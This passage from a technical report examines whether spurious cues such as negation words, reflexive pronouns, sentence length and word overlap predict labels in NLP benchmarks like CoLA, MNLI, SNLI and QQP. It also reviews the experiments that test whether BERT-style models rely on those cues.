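Rissanen Data Analysis reports a stronger test that shuffles the words within each sentence. Encoding the CoLA labels took as many bits with the shuffled sentences as with no text, whereas shuffled MNLI texts still saved a good part of the bits.

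A shuffled sentence still contains its "himself", "not", "every" or "book". If such words predicted the label well, the models could have used them, as they did in MNLI. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that word cues account for most of BERT's MCC of 0.58. It doesn't rule out every correlation between a word and a label, because CoLA is small and a rare or weak cue might save no more bits than are needed to learn it.

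Cues that depend on word order could still help. Shuffling a sentence removes the "will" pattern and the difference between "gave Bill a book" and "gave to Bill a book". A model may have memorised many short sequences that linguists often use, without having learned the general rules behind them. The shuffling result can't show whether a model memorised sequences or learned rules, and the ShortcutLens study is too small to show this.

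### Wrong and disputed labels

Some of CoLA's labels are doubtful, which makes a small group of sentences even harder to interpret. Warstadt and colleagues found that their panel of students disagreed with 13% of the published labels. They estimate that errors in extracting text from PDFs affect 1–2% of CoLA's sentences, and they attribute the rest of the disagreement to missing context or differences in dialect. If sentences with reflexives are typical, such a panel would reject the labels of about eight of the 60 in the annotated set.

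Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for mislabelled sentences by listing the ten whose labels were hardest for BERT to predict. One, "John promise Mary to shave himself", is labelled "acceptable". The reflexive is correct because John would do the shaving, but "promise" lacks its ending, perhaps because of a scanning or typing error. BERT's prediction fits English grammar better than the label does, since BERT gave "acceptable" about a sixth of the probability that a model without the text would have given it.

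Ethayarajh and colleagues also question the label of "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA marks as unacceptable although "chew" doesn't always need an object. Other sentences on the list are labelled correctly, but BERT misclassified them. The hardest was "Wash you!", which BERT wrongly accepted. The understood subject of a command is "you", so the object has to be "yourself".

A model that took reflexives as a sign of an unacceptable sentence would make both errors, rejecting the sentence with "himself" and accepting the one without "yourself". This could easily be a coincidence, since these are only two sentences from a list of extreme cases, and the missing verb ending is a good reason to reject the first.

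### Minimal pairs as a cleaner test

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. Marvin and Linzen used templates to generate about 350,000 such pairs for reflexives and other constructions. They tested language models without fine-tuning them on acceptability, and counted a pair as correct if the model gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Both sentences in a reflexive pair contain a reflexive, so its presence alone can't show which one is acceptable.

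Marvin and Linzen tested two versions of an LSTM, a kind of network common before BERT, and a model that counts sequences of up to five words. All three learned from the same 90 million words of Wikipedia, and one LSTM also trained on grammatical categories. Crowd workers chose the better sentence in the same pairs.

| Accuracy on reflexive pairs (%) | Word sequences | LSTM | LSTM with grammar training | Humans |
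|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators embarrassed themselves / herself" | 50 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself / themselves" | 50 | 86 | 83 | 91 |
| "The manager that the architects like doubted himself / themselves" | 50 | 55 | 56 | 87 |

The model that counts word sequences was at chance on all three kinds of pair. The LSTMs did well except when a relative clause put another noun between the reflexive and its antecedent. On those pairs they were close to chance, while people chose correctly 87% of the time.

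Even in the simplest pairs, accuracy depended on the pronoun. The LSTM with grammar training got 100% of the pairs right for "himself" and "themselves", but only 49% for "herself". Marvin and Linzen suggest that "herself" is less frequent, so the model may have learned less about it. Alternatively, the model may have tended not to connect "herself" with nouns such as "surgeon".

Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, report that Hu and colleagues objected to the test itself because of these two suspicions. The two sentences of a pair contain different pronouns, so a model may prefer one sentence merely because its pronoun is more common or fits a stereotype about the noun. This could make the model look better or worse at binding than it is.

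Hu and colleagues therefore kept the pronoun constant and changed the nouns. One of their sets includes these sentences:

- "The girl said that the mother saw herself" is acceptable.
- "The girls said that the mother saw herself" is also acceptable, because the plural noun is outside the clause and doesn't matter.
- "The girl said that the mothers saw herself" is unacceptable.

Hu and colleagues compared the average probability of "herself" in each context and counted a set as correct only if it was lowest for the unacceptable sentences. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time, rather than half the time, as with pairs. The models did better than in Marvin and Linzen's test, and Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had learned more about reflexives than earlier results had suggested.

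Niu and Penn agree with the new design but not with the scoring, because an average can hide many individual errors. In one comparison, two models both had an accuracy of 100%, but their probabilities had correlations of 0.25 and 0.73 with the correct judgments. They also report that 44.3% of the sets counted as correct showed no statistically significant difference between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. This figure overstates the problem, because some sets are very small. With four acceptable and two unacceptable sentences, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual 5% level in a two-sided version of the test they used.

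None of these experiments used a model fine-tuned on CoLA, so they can't show whether such a model treats reflexives as a cue. The sets with a constant pronoun could be adapted to test this. A classifier that relied on the presence of "herself" would give the same answer to all three sentences above, while one that applied the binding rule would reject only the last. Warstadt and Bowman proposed similar controlled tests as a next step, with sentence length and word choice held constant.

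## Does sentence length give the label away?

Sentence length has no meaning of its own, so if it predicts a label, the reason must be how people made the dataset or something else that varies with length, such as sentence complexity. Length is a useful cue in SNLI but a poor one in MNLI. In QQP, the difference in length between the two questions helps predict the label. Nobody seems to have published how often each label occurs at each length in SST-2 or CoLA.

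When an example has two sentences, it is easy to confuse the length of the hypothesis, the difference in length between the two sentences, and the number of words changed. Suppose the premise is "A man in a red coat is walking his dog", which has ten words. The hypothesis "A man is walking his dog" has six words, so the difference in length is four, and a worker could produce it by deleting four words and adding none. The hypothesis "Nobody in this whole park owns any kind of pet" has ten words, so there is no difference in length. But the only word it shares with the premise is "in", so a worker would have to delete nine words and add nine. A hypothesis-only baseline can use the length of the hypothesis but neither of the other two properties.

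### Hypothesis length in SNLI and MNLI

Gururangan and colleagues measured SNLI's hypotheses in tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments, compared with the one-third expected by chance. *WikiCheck* (2021) also found that entailments were shorter in SNLI's training data, and that lengths were more balanced in MNLI.

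The example in SNLI's guidelines shows the same difference. The entailment, "There are animals outdoors", has four words, and the neutral hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", has eight. Adding detail to make a hypothesis neutral takes more words than writing a vague entailment.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailments by removing words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailments contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. About 96% of such hypotheses are therefore entailments, but they make up only 3% of the data, so the cue could add at most three points to a model's accuracy. More than 90% of entailments contain at least one new word, so most of the shortening must involve new words, as in "There are animals outdoors".

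For MNLI, the best figures come from *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), which compares three datasets. The table gives the mean number of words per hypothesis, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 6.8 (2.90) | 8.3 (3.36) | 7.4 (2.90) |
| MNLI | 10.4 (4.71) | 10.9 (4.46) | 9.7 (3.99) |
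| Adversarial NLI | 10.3 (4.44) | 9.4 (4.49) | 11.4 (6.51) |

They describe the lengths as "roughly the same" for all labels within each dataset. That is fair for MNLI, where average hypothesis lengths differ by at most 1.2 words between labels, while hypotheses with the same label typically fall about four words from their mean. The label accounts for about 1% of the variance in hypothesis length. The description is less accurate for SNLI, where the label accounts for about 4% and the gap between entailment and neutral is nearly half a standard deviation.

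If the lengths followed bell curves with these means and standard deviations, the best rule based on length alone would correctly label about 38% of MNLI's hypotheses and 40% of SNLI's, compared with 33% for guessing. Real lengths are skewed, so the true figures will differ somewhat. But fastText did far better on both datasets using only the hypotheses, so most of its success must have come from particular words.

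Hypothesis length varies with genre almost as much as with the label. MNLI hypotheses average 9.9 words in the genres that appear in the training set and 10.8 in the others. Gururangan and colleagues thought the variety of genres might explain why length is less informative in MNLI than in SNLI.

The order of the labels by length also differs between the datasets. Entailments are shortest in SNLI, contradictions in MNLI and neutral hypotheses in Adversarial NLI. A length rule learned from one dataset would therefore often mislead a model on another, even though the three labels are the same. The MNLI order also shows that the negation cue is not just an effect of length, since adding "not" makes a sentence longer but contradictions have the lowest mean length.

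*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) treats the length of the hypothesis and its ratio to the length of the premise as separate features. Hypotheses of the same length can have different ratios, since a ten-word hypothesis is half as long as a twenty-word premise but twice as long as a five-word one. A hypothesis longer than its premise probably adds information, which should favour the neutral label.

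### Stop words and length in film reviews

In sentiment classification, length is often a hypothetical worry. *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022) explains spurious cues with the example that a model could classify reviews by length if positive ones happened to be longer than negative ones. The paper measured the information in stop words, very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", but did not test the length example.

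They deleted every word except the stop words from each text, shuffled the stop words and fine-tuned BERT on the result. On SST-2, BERT was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.4% with the full text. A simple score based on how much more often each stop word occurs in positive than in negative training examples did slightly better, at 62.4%. BERT's accuracy from stop words alone was higher on IMDB film reviews (68.7%) and Yelp reviews (77.3%).

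This gives some indirect evidence about length, because the number of stop words in a shuffled list roughly indicates how long the text was. If length were a strong cue in SST-2, BERT should have scored well above 60.3%. Even the ten points it gained need not come from length, because the standard stop word list that Liusie and colleagues used includes "not" and "no". Longer texts also contain more stop words, so many weak associations with the label can add up. That may be why stop words predict the label better in IMDB, whose reviews average 231 tokens, than in SST-2, whose sentences average 19 according to Ravuru and Srivastava.

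Liusie and colleagues then tested whether models trained on full IMDB reviews had learned the stop-word cue. BERT classified 57.7% of other IMDB reviews correctly from their shuffled stop words alone, and a similar network without pretraining classified 60.0% correctly. Both were at chance on tweets. Liusie and colleagues concluded that stop words clearly biased the network without pretraining but biased BERT only mildly.

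None of this shows a length effect in SST-2. Liusie and colleagues used 6,920 whole training sentences, whereas GLUE's training set consists mostly of fragments, in which length and label could be related differently. Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns are short pieces of code that could have counted words, but none of their ten strongest patterns for SST-2 includes length.

### What happens when length predicts the label perfectly

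Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, built a length cue into four datasets by removing training examples. From Amazon and Yelp reviews, they kept only short positive and long negative ones, with cut-offs at 92 and 127 tokens. For MNLI and QNLI, they used the combined length of both sentences. From MNLI, they kept entailments of up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45 and contradictions above 45. From QNLI, they kept "yes" pairs of up to 48 tokens and "no" pairs above that.

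They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original and the altered training sets, then scored it separately on test examples that follow the length rule and those that break it.

| Accuracy (%) | Original training: follow rule | Original training: break rule | Altered training: follow rule | Altered training: break rule | Altered training: whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.1 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 53.4 |
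| Yelp | 98.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 13.3 | 34.1 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 46.3 |

RoBERTa relied almost entirely on length when its training data was altered. Three other pretrained networks did the same on Yelp. *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (2022) reports a similar result for an RNN, an older kind of network, which scored 7.0% on reviews where the relationship between length and label was the reverse of the one in its training data.

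A perfect cue is unrealistic, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne also let the length ranges of the two classes overlap. In the unaltered data, the overlap is 92% for Amazon and about 88% for Yelp. When they reduced it to 80%, accuracy on the whole test set fell from 95% to 88% for Amazon and from 98% to 94% for Yelp. At 50% overlap, accuracy was 70% for Amazon and 75% for Yelp. A partial length cue can seriously reduce accuracy, but it has to be much stronger than the one these reviews naturally have.

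When RoBERTa is trained on the original data, its scores on examples that follow the rule and examples that break it differ by about one point or less. It therefore hardly used the length of the whole example in MNLI or QNLI. This doesn't rule out some use of the hypothesis length in MNLI, since the premise makes up most of the total length.

### A small length cue in QNLI

The last column of the table also shows how well length predicts the label in natural data. If a model gets every example that follows the rule right and every example that breaks it wrong, its accuracy on the whole test set equals the share of examples that follow the rule. So 53.4% of the Amazon reviews and 56.0% of the Yelp reviews are either short and positive or long and negative, and predicting the label from length alone is between three and six points more accurate than guessing.

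In QNLI, only 46.3% of the pairs follow the rule that short pairs contain the answer. The opposite rule, answering "yes" for pairs of more than 48 tokens, would therefore be right 53.7% of the time. With 5,463 test pairs, this 3.7-point difference from 50% is more than five times what chance typically produces, so length is a real but small cue.

A likely reason is that a longer sentence contains more facts, one of which may be the answer. For instance, the invented sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and has eight lanes" answers two questions that "The bridge is famous" doesn't. Length would then be a proxy for the amount of information in a sentence. Baillargeon and Lamontagne's figures can't confirm this, because they are based on a length that includes the question and on a single cut-off. Nobody seems to have published label rates for the length of the answer sentence alone.

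For MNLI, the score of 34.1% on the whole test set is about what guessing would give, so the rule they chose has no value there. The 13.3% on pairs that break the rule is hard to reconcile with this. If a third of the pairs follow the rule, 13.3% on the rest implies about 42% overall, whereas a score near 1% would fit the 34.1%. Either way, RoBERTa scored far below chance on the pairs that break the rule.

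### Differences in length between Quora questions

In QQP, a large difference in length is a sign that two questions are not duplicates. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models*, measured the difference relative to the shorter question:

relative difference = |L₁ − L₂| / min(L₁, L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of words. For questions of 8 and 12 words, it is 4/8 = 0.5. They sorted the 40,430 test pairs by this value and split them into four groups of similar size.

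| Relative difference in length | Pairs | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 9,836 | 41% |
| Second group | 8,890 | 45% |
| Third group | 11,133 | 38% |
| Largest | 10,571 | 24% |
| All pairs | 40,430 | 37% |

The correlation comes mostly from the last group. It is far too strong to be chance, but it can't raise accuracy on its own. Non-duplicates are the majority in every group, so a model given only the group would do best to always answer "not duplicates", as it would without the cue. The cue could still help in combination with others. The group provides about 0.019 bits of information about the label, slightly more than the shared question words and popular topics that Friedman and colleagues found in a balanced sample of QQP.

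Some of this correlation probably reflects meaning. "How do I learn the guitar at 60 without a teacher?" is longer than "How do I learn the guitar?" because it is more specific. But a small difference in length is only weak evidence that two questions mean the same thing, since questions about learning Ukrainian and learning Turkish can be equally long.

To test whether models use the cue, Jiang and colleagues removed pairs until 37% of each group were duplicates. Accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 1.5 points for the four models they tested, including a drop from 83.5% to 82.6% for BERT. They concluded that the models rely on differences in length. However, balancing the groups meant removing 3,578 non-duplicates with very different lengths. Such pairs may be easy to recognise from their content, so removing them could lower accuracy even for a model that did not use length.

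A further experiment gives little reason to think that BERT learned the length cue from QQP. Jiang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which of six length bands a text fell into from a network's internal representation of the text. For BERT, the classifier's accuracy was 72.6% before fine-tuning on QQP and 70.7% afterwards. For ESIM, an older network, training raised the classifier's accuracy from 58.3% to 65.8%.

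### Length and complexity in CoLA

Studies of length in CoLA have measured how hard sentences are for models rather than how often they are acceptable. Warstadt and Bowman found that the MCC of BERT and GPT falls steadily as sentences get longer, except for sentences of one to three words, which may give a model too little information, and the longest sentences, on which BERT does slightly better. Neither this study nor Daultani (2024), in *Examining Impact of Evaluation Dataset Characteristics on Acceptability Judgments*, reports what share of CoLA's sentences is acceptable at each length.

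Daultani was concerned that CoLA's sentences are unusually short, averaging 8 words compared with 13 to 21 in books, news articles and Wikipedia. Daultani selected 1,321 sentences whose lengths matched those in a dataset of sentences from research papers, then fine-tuned ERNIE, a network similar to BERT, on them. Its MCC was 0.07, compared with 0.55 on the full dataset. Most of the drop came from having less training data, since a random selection of the same size gave 0.18. The remaining 0.11 could be noise, because the test set for each selection had only 132 sentences.

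Longer sentences are harder in only some acceptability datasets. ERNIE did better on longer sentences in the dataset that took its sentences from research papers and used computer programs to produce the unacceptable versions. Daultani suggests that CoLA's longer sentences contain more complex grammar, but could not separate the effect of grammar from other differences between the datasets.

Other work also suggests that length is a proxy for other properties. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) estimates how many separate parts of a sentence one could change to reverse its label. In CoLA this number grows with length, while in simpler text classification tasks it soon levels off. In *RuCoLA* (2022), a Russian counterpart of CoLA, the kinds of error vary with length. Sentences of 10 to 12 tokens contain more of the grammatical errors that are hard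 for models to detect, and those of 13 to 17 contain more nonsense produced by language models, which is easier to detect.

It isn't clear which label longer sentences in CoLA should favour. They have more places for an error, but linguists often pair an unacceptable sentence with an acceptable one of nearly the same length. An error can also be an extra word or a missing one. "Betsy buttered at the toast" has a word too many, and "Cynthia chewed", according to its label, has too few. Since 70.5% of all sentences are acceptable, a classifier that uses only length could be more accurate than one that accepts every sentence only if most sentences of some length were unacceptable.

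## Do trained models depend on the cues?

A cue in the data shows only that a model could take a shortcut. BERT and RoBERTa do worse on important negations, and older models did worse on the hard part of MNLI, but those examples may just be harder to understand. To test reliance more directly, researchers add a cue to existing examples, compare examples where it points to the right and to the wrong label, remove whole classes of words, or train a model on data that fits two rules to see which it follows. The results suggest that models partly rely on the cues, to a degree that varies with the cue, the dataset and the model. Negation has been studied most, but the best-known test of it is hard to interpret, and no experiment isolates reflexive pronouns.

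### Adding a cue to existing examples

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors made by a leading MNLI model of the time and attributed 29 to word overlap, 13 to negation words and 3 to a premise much longer than the hypothesis. They then built large test sets to provoke such errors, an approach that Schlegel and colleagues describe as increasingly popular.

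The construction relies on logic. Adding a statement that is always true to either sentence doesn't change whether one entails or contradicts the other, so Naik and colleagues could alter every pair in MNLI's development set and keep its label:

- For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" to the end of the hypothesis.
- For the word overlap test, they added "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also occur in the premise.
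- For the length test, they added "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise.

All six models they tested predate BERT. The table gives their accuracy on the genres in the training set.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary pairs | Negation | Word overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM (source of the 100 errors) | 74.2 | 39.5 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
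| Single BiLSTM with attention | 71.3 | 49.5 | 53.7 | 48.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 43.7 | 53.6 | 48.0 |
| Average | 70.5 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 52.8 |

The negation phrase lowers accuracy by 23 points on average, but "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowers it by 17. Only about six points of the drop can therefore be attributed to "false" and "not", so the full drop is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it looks.

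The kind of error the models made is also evidence against a negation shortcut. A model that took "not" as a sign of contradiction would wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on the negation test, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in such errors. The models wrongly answered "neutral" more often instead, and Naik and colleagues concluded that the lower word overlap had a stronger effect than the negation.

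Despite the odd added phrases, human annotators agreed with the labels on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs. Naik and colleagues report no agreement figure for the negation test.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the models were unable to handle the altered pairs or had never seen anything like them. They took ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model, both trained on MNLI, and trained them further on a few altered pairs. About 100 pairs closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap on the negation and word overlap tests, without hurting its performance on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the tests had exposed something missing from MNLI's training data rather than a limit of the networks.

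A network could also do as well on the negation test as on ordinary pairs by learning to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained the plain BiLSTM on MNLI plus a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" added. It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, close to its score on ordinary pairs. When the added phrase was "green is not red", it scored 49.0%, so it had not learned to ignore irrelevant negations in general.

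The length test provides little evidence about the cue described in the previous section, because it lengthens the premise, whereas the weak correlation in MNLI is with the length of the hypothesis. The test's effect also differs widely between models. ESIM lost only 2.5 points, and further training on altered pairs did not recover them.

### When the cue points to the wrong label

Friedman and colleagues sorted the sentence pairs without changing them. Their program learns a grammar that generates both sentences of a pair together. The grammar can produce the same word in both, replace one word with another, add a word or leave one out. For each training pair, the program finds the most probable way the grammar could have produced it, without using the label. It then treats each part of that derivation as a possible cue, ranks the parts by mutual information with the label, and groups similar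 ones. The computation is very slow for long sentences, so the researchers used only shorter pairs, which make up about 70% of QQP.

They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same training pairs. For each pattern, they compared accuracy on supporting examples and counter-examples in the validation set.

| Pattern in QQP | Usual label (share) | BERT: supporting | BERT: counter | RoBERTa: supporting | RoBERTa: counter |
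|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | Not duplicates (61.6%) | 85.4 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Added words | Not duplicates (60.7%) | 86.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| Changed question word | Not duplicates (70.8%) | 87.4 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| How-to questions | Duplicates (66.2%) | 90.3 | 71.2 | 92.3 | 73.0 |
| Discussion topics | Duplicates (82.9%) | 98.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 | 66.7 |
| Same question word | Duplicates (60.3%) | 90.3 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

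BERT correctly classified 98.4% of duplicate question pairs that share a discussion topic, such as a presidential candidate, but only 56.9% of non-duplicate pairs that share one. For pairs that share a question word, the gap is 15 points.

Friedman and colleagues' results for added and deleted words don't support their description of the gap as consistent for all the patterns, or their suggestion that the models may exploit every available feature. Neither model showed a gap of more than about two points for these two patterns, and BERT did slightly better on the counter-examples for deleted words. They are the most common patterns in the table and the most closely related to length, since adding a word makes one question longer. Jiang and colleagues likewise found only small effects of differences in length.

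The large gaps may overstate how much the models rely on the patterns. Two questions that share a topic and much of their wording but ask different things are hard to tell apart, whatever method a model uses. Wrong labels also make up a larger share of the counter-examples. Suppose that 85 of 100 pairs on a popular topic really are duplicates, and that 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A perfect model would then agree with 99% of the "duplicates" labels but only 77% of the "not duplicates" labels, because almost a quarter of the pairs labelled "not duplicates" would be mislabelled duplicates. QQP's labels are unclear enough for this to matter. But BERT's 56.9% is well below 77%, so errors at this rate can't explain the whole gap.

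Edited examples give better evidence, because each one can be compared with its original. Friedman and colleagues edited examples from SNLI, where added detail is a cue for "neutral". They took contradictions that BERT had labelled correctly and put an adjective before the subject of the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise describes a man photographing nature, and the hypothesis describes a man photographing a wedding. Calling him "a sad man" in the hypothesis doesn't remove the contradiction. Yet for 45.6% of the contradictions, at least one added adjective made BERT switch to "neutral".

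These errors go in the direction the cue predicts, unlike those on Naik and colleagues' negation test. But the error rate depends on how many adjectives Friedman and colleagues tried for each example. If each of ten adjectives independently had a 6% chance of misleading BERT, at least one would mislead it 46% of the time.

A similar edit tested whether BERT relies on opposites, such as "black" and "white", as a cue for contradiction. In one pair, the premise has two black dogs on a beach, and the edited hypothesis has the dogs playing with a white ball. The correct label is neutral because the colours describe different things. BERT predicted "contradiction" for at least one version in 71.1% of cases.

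In both edits, the pattern involves the premise as well as the hypothesis. When Friedman and colleagues replaced their SNLI patterns with simpler features, such as whether the hypothesis contains the word "human", the difference between supporting examples and counter-examples shrank. BERT's errors therefore seem to depend more on how the two sentences differ than on whether a single word is present. Counting how often "not" appears with each label may be a poor way to predict where a model will fail.

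### Removing whole classes of words

A model that depends on a cue should do worse without it. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find all the words of one class, such as nouns or adverbs, and deleted them from eight GLUE tasks. They did this for eight word classes, deleting the words from the training data, the evaluation data or both, for a total of 192 experiments, all with RoBERTa.

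Under the usual tagging conventions, "not" and "never" are adverbs, "no", "every" and "some" are determiners, and reflexives are pronouns. The table shows how many points RoBERTa lost when a word class was missing from both the training and evaluation data.

| Task | Score with all words | Adverbs | Determiners | Pronouns | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (MCC × 100) | 64.1 | 8.5 | 10 | 21 | 30 | 44 |
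| MNLI | 87.9 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 2.5 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

In MNLI, adverbs matter as much as verbs. Since "not" and "never" are adverbs, this fits Perez and colleagues' finding that logical words are important there. Without adverbs, RoBERTa's score drops by less than a point in QNLI and QQP, as expected, since a negation rarely decides the label in those tasks. Determiners, which include "no" and most quantifiers, matter little outside CoLA. Without them, RoBERTa's score in MNLI drops by about two points.

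These losses could reflect either a shortcut or correct use of a word's meaning. Deleting words can change the correct label, as in the tests that delete a single word, but Talman and colleagues kept the original labels. The adverb class also includes many words unrelated to negation.

CoLA shows the problem most clearly. Without pronouns, "Bo loves himself" and "Bo loves themselves" both become "Bo loves", but one is labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable, so no model could get both right. The 21-point loss therefore does not show whether RoBERTa treats reflexives as a cue, and reflexives are only a small part of the pronouns removed.

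Talman and colleagues put more weight on how high the scores remain. RoBERTa still gets 88.8% of SST-2 right without nouns. They conclude that most GLUE tasks don't require understanding what the sentences mean. That conclusion goes too far, because a sentence with words missing can still convey a good deal. Without its nouns, one of their examples reads "it proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding", which still shows that the reviewer liked the film.

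A model can also guess some of the missing words. In MRPC, a GLUE task similar to QQP but with sentences from news articles, RoBERTa correctly guessed one missing verb in 66.4% of cases, and in 31.1% when all the other verbs were missing too. The high scores do show that the remaining words are usually enough to predict the label.

Most of these experiments also use models trained on damaged sentences, and such models may have learned different rules from an ordinary model. In the one exception, RoBERTa was fine-tuned on complete sentences and evaluated on damaged ones. When nouns were removed only from the test sentences, its accuracy was 72.9% on MNLI and 72.6% on QQP, compared with 77.5% and 84.2% when they were also removed from the training data. An ordinary model thus relies on nouns more than the tasks require.

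### Choosing between two rules

In real datasets, nobody knows exactly which rules would fit the labels. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Learning Which Features Matter* by generating sentences whose labels fit exactly two intended rules. One rule uses a surface feature that requires no grammar, such as whether the sentence is longer than a certain number of words. The other uses a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing".

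Each experiment has three steps:

1. Check that the model can learn each rule on its own.
2. Fine-tune it on sentences where both rules always give the same answer. For example, every sentence with an "-ing" main verb is long, and every other sentence is short.
3. Test it on sentences where the rules disagree, such as short ones with an "-ing" main verb.

The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and those of the grammatical rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical rules with five surface rules to make 20 tasks. The surface rules depend on the sentence's length and on whether it contains "the", starts with "the", has "the" before "a", or is in title case.

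Researchers pretrained 12 small versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the published model, which had seen about 30 billion. Most versions could learn either a surface rule or a grammatical one when the training data fit only that rule. When the data fit both, all 12 mostly followed the surface rule. Only the published RoBERTa preferred the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. A model can therefore learn a grammatical property without preferring to use it, and that preference takes far more pretraining to develop.

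A few counter-examples in the training data can be enough to make a model favor a grammatical rule over a surface cue. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit the grammatical rule but not the surface cue. Models pretrained on a billion words began to favor the rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences were replaced. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million never fully switched to the rule. In one task, 10 such sentences among 10,000 were enough for the published RoBERTa. This matters for GLUE because its cues usually have many more exceptions than that. In SNLI, for instance, more than 40% of the examples with a negation are not contradictions.

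The published RoBERTa usually followed the grammatical rule even when the presence of "the" predicted the label perfectly. None of the surface rules involves negation, so it is uncertain whether the same would hold for "not", which carries much more meaning than "the".

The models favoured length least of the surface rules. Most preferred grammar to length even without counter-examples. This seems to contradict Baillargeon and Lamontagne, whose RoBERTa relied almost entirely on length when length perfectly predicted the labels in MNLI or QNLI. The results probably differ because finding a verb that ends in "-ing" is easy for RoBERTa, whereas working out whether one sentence entails another is hard. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data to learn a preference for such complex properties. A model may well ignore length when a simple grammatical rule is available and rely on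 length when the task is difficult.

### Word overlap and differences between models

Word overlap is the best-known alternative to the cues in this report's title, and there is stronger evidence that models use it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs labelled entailment in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but only 261 such pairs with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a negation cue for them and keep the overlap rule for the rest. Their test set, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the overlap is complete but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT correctly labelled nearly all the entailments in HANS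 but did far worse than chance on the other pairs, and it got every pair with subject and object swapped wrong. Crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds (75% and 77%). For QQP, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a similar test with pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on PAWS. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its PAWS score to 85.0%.

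Similar models can differ greatly in how much they rely on a cue such as word overlap. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores and found that their accuracies on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule ranged from 5% to 55%. Many of the results above come from a single fine-tuned model, so they may not hold for another copy.

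Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that model size and training time also affect how much a model relies on overlap. After six passes through MNLI, the large RoBERTa was right on 92.4% of the HANS overlap pairs that break the rule and almost all of those that follow it. With longer training, the smaller BERT rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on pairs that break the rule but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on those that follow it. It relied less on overlap, but its overall accuracy on a balanced set would have risen only from about 50% to 53%. On PAWS, even the best model in the study scored only 42.0% on the pairs that break the rule.

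### Do models still use the premise?

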